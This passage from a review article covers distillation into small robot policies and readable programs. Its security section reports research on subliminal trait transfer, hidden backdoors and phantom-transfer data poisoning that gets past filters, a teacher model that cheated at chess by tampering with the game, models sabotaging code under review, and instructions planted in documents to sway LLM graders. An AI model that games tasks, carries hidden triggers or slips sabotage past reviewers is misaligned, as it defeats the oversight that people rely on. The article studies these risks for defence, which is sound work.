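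Li and colleagues report that the student came within two points of the programs on LIBERO and LIBERO-PRO. It did much worse on two other sets of tasks, scoring 61.0% against the programs' 97.1% on robosuite and 47.2% against 68.0% on RoboLab, where slow simulation left it with fewer examples.

The two also failed under different conditions. When the team moved the camera without giving the system its new position, the programs' success rate fell to 9%, while the student's was 69%. The programs use the camera's old position to convert a point in the image into a position in the room, and nothing in the code checks whether the camera has moved. They did better under hidden hardware faults that left the camera in place. A programmer who anticipated camera movement could add a check, for example by comparing where the camera sees the gripper with the position calculated from the joint angles.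 The student's tolerance of camera movement may come more from pi-0.5's earlier training than from its training with the programs.

### Code that supervises a network

VLAs and programs can both carry on after something has gone wrong. If a bowl slips from the gripper, a VLA may still move to the plate and open its empty gripper there. A program may try to put a bowl into a drawer that has been pushed shut since the program opened it.

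In *Predictive Code Worlds*, Wang, Mai and colleagues (2026) have the agent that writes the robot's program also write down what a measurement should show after each step, such as how far the drawer is open. During development, they cause faults on purpose and let a check influence the program only if it reliably identifies them. These checks nearly tripled the success rate when something undid a step that the program had already confirmed. With the full method, programs written by a small open model, Qwen3.8-Flash, succeeded in 89.4% of trials on 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks, compared with 63.8% for ASPIRE with the same model.

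Wang and colleagues' RoboDuo uses code to supervise VLAs. A program runs one VLA on the whole task, then uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is complete. If it isn't, a second VLA, trained on short steps such as "grasp the black bowl", works through the remaining steps with up to three tries at each. This raised pi-0.5's average on LIBERO-PRO from 32.1% to 39.3%. On a real robot sorting fruit, successes rose from 11 to 16 out of 30, a difference that could be due to chance. The program can only use skills the VLAs already have, so supervision added almost nothing where the first VLA scored almost zero.

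A small distilled language model can also do the supervising. In *AgenticRoboRL*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to direct a VLA, using successful runs by a 27-billion-parameter teacher that also had notes on each task. The student's success on LIBERO-PRO rose from 18.1% to 65.1%, and reinforcement learning then raised it to 71.0%, compared with 74.0% for the teacher and 50.0% for the VLA alone. The gains carried over to LIBERO-Plus, whose perturbations the student had never seen, where its success rose from 19.2% to 72.2%. The teacher is an open model well below the frontier, but this is still ordinary distillation from a language model.

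## Security: inherited traits, readable rules and code review

A robot program that can't open a drawer fails in its first trial, but security problems can pass ordinary tests because they often appear only on inputs that nobody thought to try or that an attacker chose. For example, a student network may have inherited a trait from its teacher that is unrelated to its task, or a program may contain a flaw that every reviewer missed.

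### Traits hidden in numbers

In July 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a student can acquire a trait from its teacher through data that never mention the trait. They called this *subliminal learning* and found it in GPT-4.1 and several other models. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

1. A system prompt, which is a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, tells the teacher that it loves cats.
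2. The teacher continues thousands of sequences of three-digit numbers.
3. Software discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the right format.
4. The student, a copy of the same base model without the system prompt, trains on 10,000 of the remaining answers.
5. The researchers put 50 questions about its preferences to the student, 100 times each, and count how often it mentions cats.

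The result depends heavily on how the student trains, as Feng, Springer and colleagues found in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026). After training on 25,800 number sequences, one student named the cat as its favorite animal 87% of the time and another only 3% of the time. In the second student, training could change every weight. The first used a *low-rank adapter*, which keeps the original weights fixed and adds a correction to them:

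W = W₀ + (α/r) · B · A

Here W₀ is a table of original weights, B and A are much thinner tables, r is the rank (their width), and α sets the size of the correction. If W₀ has 4,000 rows and 4,000 columns, full training adjusts 16 million numbers, while a rank-1 adapter adjusts 8,000.

Feng and colleagues found that such a tight restriction strengthened the transfer. Penalizing large weight changes also strengthened it, as did training on more number sequences, as long as they were new. They suggest that these measures favor simple changes to the model, and that a love of cats may be a simpler explanation of the numbers than many separate quirks. Adapters and large synthetic datasets are both common in distillation because they are cheap.

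Nief and colleagues concluded that the effect is an artifact of adapters because it disappeared under full training and was strongest at middling ranks. But when Feng and colleagues tuned the learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for every rank, the peak at middling ranks went away. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) also found some transfer without adapters in a network of 160 million parameters.

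A tester can easily miss an inherited trait. In one of Nief and colleagues' experiments, the student was trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT. When tested with the same prompt, it mentioned wolves, the teacher's favorite animal, in 97.9% of its answers. Without a system prompt, it mentioned them in 13.0%, not far above the 8.9% for an untrained copy.

### Why a different base model helps

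Cloud and colleagues found no trait transfer from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model, and they offered a theory of why teacher and student must share a base model. If both start from the same weights, the teacher's trait corresponds to a small shift in those weights. A student that learns to match the teacher's numbers shifts its own weights in a similar direction and so picks up the trait. A student with a different base model would shift its weights differently to match the same numbers.

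*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) supports this for models of ordinary size. With an OLMo teacher and a Qwen student, the student named the teacher's favorite animal no more often than before training, for any of the three animals tested. With a Qwen teacher and an OLMo student, the largest increase was 1.3 percentage points.

Tang and colleagues tested far more combinations, mostly with small models, and found that a shared base is not strictly necessary. They compared each student with control students trained on numbers from a teacher without the preference. The table shows how many students developed a stronger preference than every control, and the median increase among those students.

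| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Median increase (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, training data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes (160 and 410 million parameters) | 18% | 1.9 |
| Different designs (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 |

Even the effect in the last row is too large to be explained by chance, but it is small. The median also hides some outliers, including one student with different starting weights and data order whose preference rose by 61 points. Many of the strongest transfers between different Pythia models came after long training that had also damaged the student's command of language.

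The protection is weaker when the student learns from the teacher's probabilities. With that method, a preference for bears passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairs. Some of this transfer is easy to explain, because the teacher's probabilities include one for the word "bear" at every position, even if the word never appears in the text. When Tang and colleagues left animal names out of the loss, almost nothing passed from the 160-million-parameter model to the 410-million-parameter one.

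A small open model that learns from a closed frontier model's text runs a fairly low risk of inheriting a trait this way, because the two come from different families and the frontier model's developer usually hides the probabilities. Small size may also help, since the 160-million-parameter student picked up little from larger models in its own family. The risk is higher when a model produces training data for a copy of itself, or when a company distills one of its own models using the full probabilities.

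### Backdoors and poisoned data

*Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026) tested traits more worrying than a fondness for cats, always with a teacher and student from the same base model. One was a *backdoor*, a behavior that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. The teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a female name. The student, which had seen only numbers from the teacher, answered in French for 23.5% of prompts with female names and 0.0% of those with male names. Testing it without female names would not have revealed the backdoor.

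In another experiment, the teacher cheated at computer chess by tampering with the game. Its student attempted this in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the same model without the training. Both students learned from their teachers' probabilities for the 32 most likely next words or numbers, so the results apply less to students that see only text. However, a student trained only on the text of a letter-counting teacher's answers to unrelated questions still improved at counting letters, from 27.3% to 59.8%.

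Someone could also deliberately plant a trait in training data. Feng and colleagues describe an experiment called *phantom transfer*, in which a teacher model with a preference, such as one for the United Kingdom, answered everyday instructions. Hand-written rules and a language model then removed answers that hinted at the preference. Students trained on the remaining answers still acquired the preference, including some from other model families. Later work found that subtle traces had survived the filters and that people and language models could often spot them. Using a different base model therefore gives less protection when the data are ordinary prose.

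A student model with a narrow task has fewer ways to express an inherited trait. A network that can output only "spam" or "legitimate" can't tamper with a chess game, but it could learn to favor messages from one company. Independently labeled test data would reveal this bias only if they included enough of that company's messages.

### The case for code that people review

In 2024, Segerie and Gédéon, of the French AI safety center CeSIA, proposed *constructability*, in which large models write AI systems as plain code instead of serving as the systems themselves. Its main appeal is that nobody could find the French backdoor by looking through a network's weights, whereas a program with the same behavior would need a condition about names somewhere in its code.

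The model that writes the code is confined to a laboratory because nobody can guarantee that it is safe. It submits each feature or correction as a *pull request*, a proposed change that others check before it becomes part of the program. Language models review the change, automated tests run on each module, and people audit the result. Only the audited program leaves the laboratory. Where plain code can't do the job, the program may call small networks, each trained for one narrow task.

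Stockfish is Segerie and Gédéon's best precedent. Between versions 1 and 10, its rating rose from 2748 to 3528 while its code stayed at about 14,000 lines. This is good evidence that years of reviewed changes can produce superhuman play and keep the program manageable. But a small network then proved stronger than the hand-written evaluation, which the developers had deleted before Segerie and Gédéon made their proposal.

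They acknowledge the objection that people never managed to write good plain code for playing Go or recognizing photographs. They call it "a central crux" whether such abilities require a large, densely connected network. They reply that people are slow programmers and that future models could put in far more work. They estimate that the question-answering system Watson took about 100 person-years, and they cite a forecast that a 2030 model could do 1.8 million years' worth. The cost of writing code has fallen sharply since 2024, as the rewrite of Bun showed. That doesn't settle the crux, because Bun's developers had a working program to copy, and nobody has a plain-code program that can recognize a daisy.

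Segerie and Gédéon trained separate small networks to detect the petals, central disk, leaves and stems of daisies, then combined them into a flower detector. It was right 76% of the time on a test where guessing would score 50%. A single small network scored 92%, so the modular version made three times as many errors. However, they could swap in a different petal detector without a noticeable loss, as a repairable system should allow. They had to sort the image pieces by hand because the language models of the time were too unreliable at it.

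Every part of that detector is still a network, so it gives no evidence that plain code can recognize what is in an image. It also wasn't tested on language, where the parts are harder to name than petals and stems. The programs that missed a description of cold bridging because it didn't use the usual phrase are a small example of this problem.

The other difficulty is size. Segerie and Gédéon estimate that a person who learned one concept a minute for 20 years would know about 10 million concepts, which would take 100 million lines of code at ten lines each. At an assumed rate of 200 lines an hour, a reviewer would need about an hour for the three programs for one ExecJudges search topic, 70 hours for Stockfish's 14,000 lines, and 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work, for the 100 million lines. Segerie and Gédéon propose dividing the code into modules and having language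 models do much of the reviewing and testing. People would then have to trust the reviewing models, although the proposal starts from the premise that large models can't yet be trusted.

### How often reviewers find flaws

AI-written code often contains security flaws. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026) cites an early test of GitHub Copilot in which about 40% of 1,689 programs were vulnerable. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of samples from various models failed, with newer and larger models doing no better. It also cites a survey of public projects that found at least one detectable weakness in 12.1% of 7,703 AI-written files, with the highest rates in Python. The Copilot test used tasks chosen to invite dangerous mistakes, which probably explains part of the difference between its result and the survey's.

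*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) ran an automatic scanner on 675 changes that AI agents had proposed, and the scanner raised 853 warnings. The largest group of warnings concerned text patterns that can take extremely long to process on certain inputs, so an attacker could stall the program. This weakness matters for generated spam filters and grading programs because they consist largely of text patterns. A simple remedy is to run the programs under time and memory limits with no network access, as Agichtein and colleagues already do.

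People seem to review such code less carefully than they should. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* cites an experiment in which participants with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, yet were more likely to believe it was secure. *Securing AI-Generated Code* reports that developers trust generated code too much and skip critical review. Neither finding shows how many flaws a careful human reviewer would catch. Agichtein and colleagues call their programs readable but did not measure how well people can read and check them.

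*Broken by Default* (2026) used a solver to prove that 90 pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable, then asked the models that had written them to look for security problems. The models found the flaw in 70 of the 89 completed reviews (one timed out). CodeQL, a widely used scanner that searches code for known patterns, found none of the 90. The models could evidently recognize mistakes they hadn't avoided while writing, so a separate review step is well worth adding.

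A 79% detection rate is still low for a program that has to withstand attack. If a program contained ten such flaws and the reviewer's chance of finding each were independent, it would find all ten only about 9% of the time. These flaws were also accidental, whereas entrants in the Underhanded C Contest competed to write innocent-looking code that did something malicious, often through what could pass for an honest mistake. To rule out sabotage, a reviewer would have to catch every bug that could serve as cover. Having a model review its own work offers little protection if the model is the saboteur. Segerie and Gédéon set this possibility aside as a working assumption, and they consider their argument for safety weaker than their argument for feasibility.

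Strict coding rules can make code easier to review. NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, for example, requires nearly every loop to have a fixed maximum number of repetitions that a tool can check. Short programs with a narrow purpose can follow such rules more easily than a general AI system.

### When the attacker can read the rules

Readable code helps attackers as well as reviewers. Anyone who obtains a keyword filter's code can work out which messages it will let through without sending any, whereas people attacking a neural network have to search for weaknesses by trial and error, as they did with KataGo.

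Agichtein and colleagues warn that if they released an ExecJudges grading program, the developer of a search engine could read it and tune results to its rules. They did not test this risk, or resistance to *keyword stuffing*, the practice of filling a page with search terms. Language models that grade documents have a related weakness, since query terms and instructions placed in a document can affect their grades. A program that calls no model can't follow an instruction in the text, although extra query terms may well distort its grades.

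Pattern lists also tend to miss anything their writers didn't foresee, even when nobody is trying to hide it. CodeQL's score of zero is an extreme case. A trained network can recognize variants that match no list, and the small filters that da Cruz Filho and colleagues distilled handled adversarial prompts about as well as their much larger teacher. Neither result tests a keyword filter and a small classifier against the same attacker, so they don't establish which is harder to evade. Phantom transfer is a reason not to rely on either approach, since the data got past both hand-written rules and a language model that knew what to look for.

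Once someone has identified a trick, rules are usually faster to patch than a classifier. A maintainer can add a pattern, rerun the saved cases and release the fix within minutes. The owner of a classifier first has to collect and label examples of the trick, which usually takes longer than the retraining.

But a quick patch may cover only the variant that prompted it. When Opus revised its grading programs to correct known errors, the programs did no better on new passages. Attackers can also produce new variants at will. Retraining on varied examples is more likely to cover unseen variants, although it failed to do so for KataGo. A team that runs both kinds of filter can block a new trick with a rule the same day and add the intercepted messages to the classifier's next training set.
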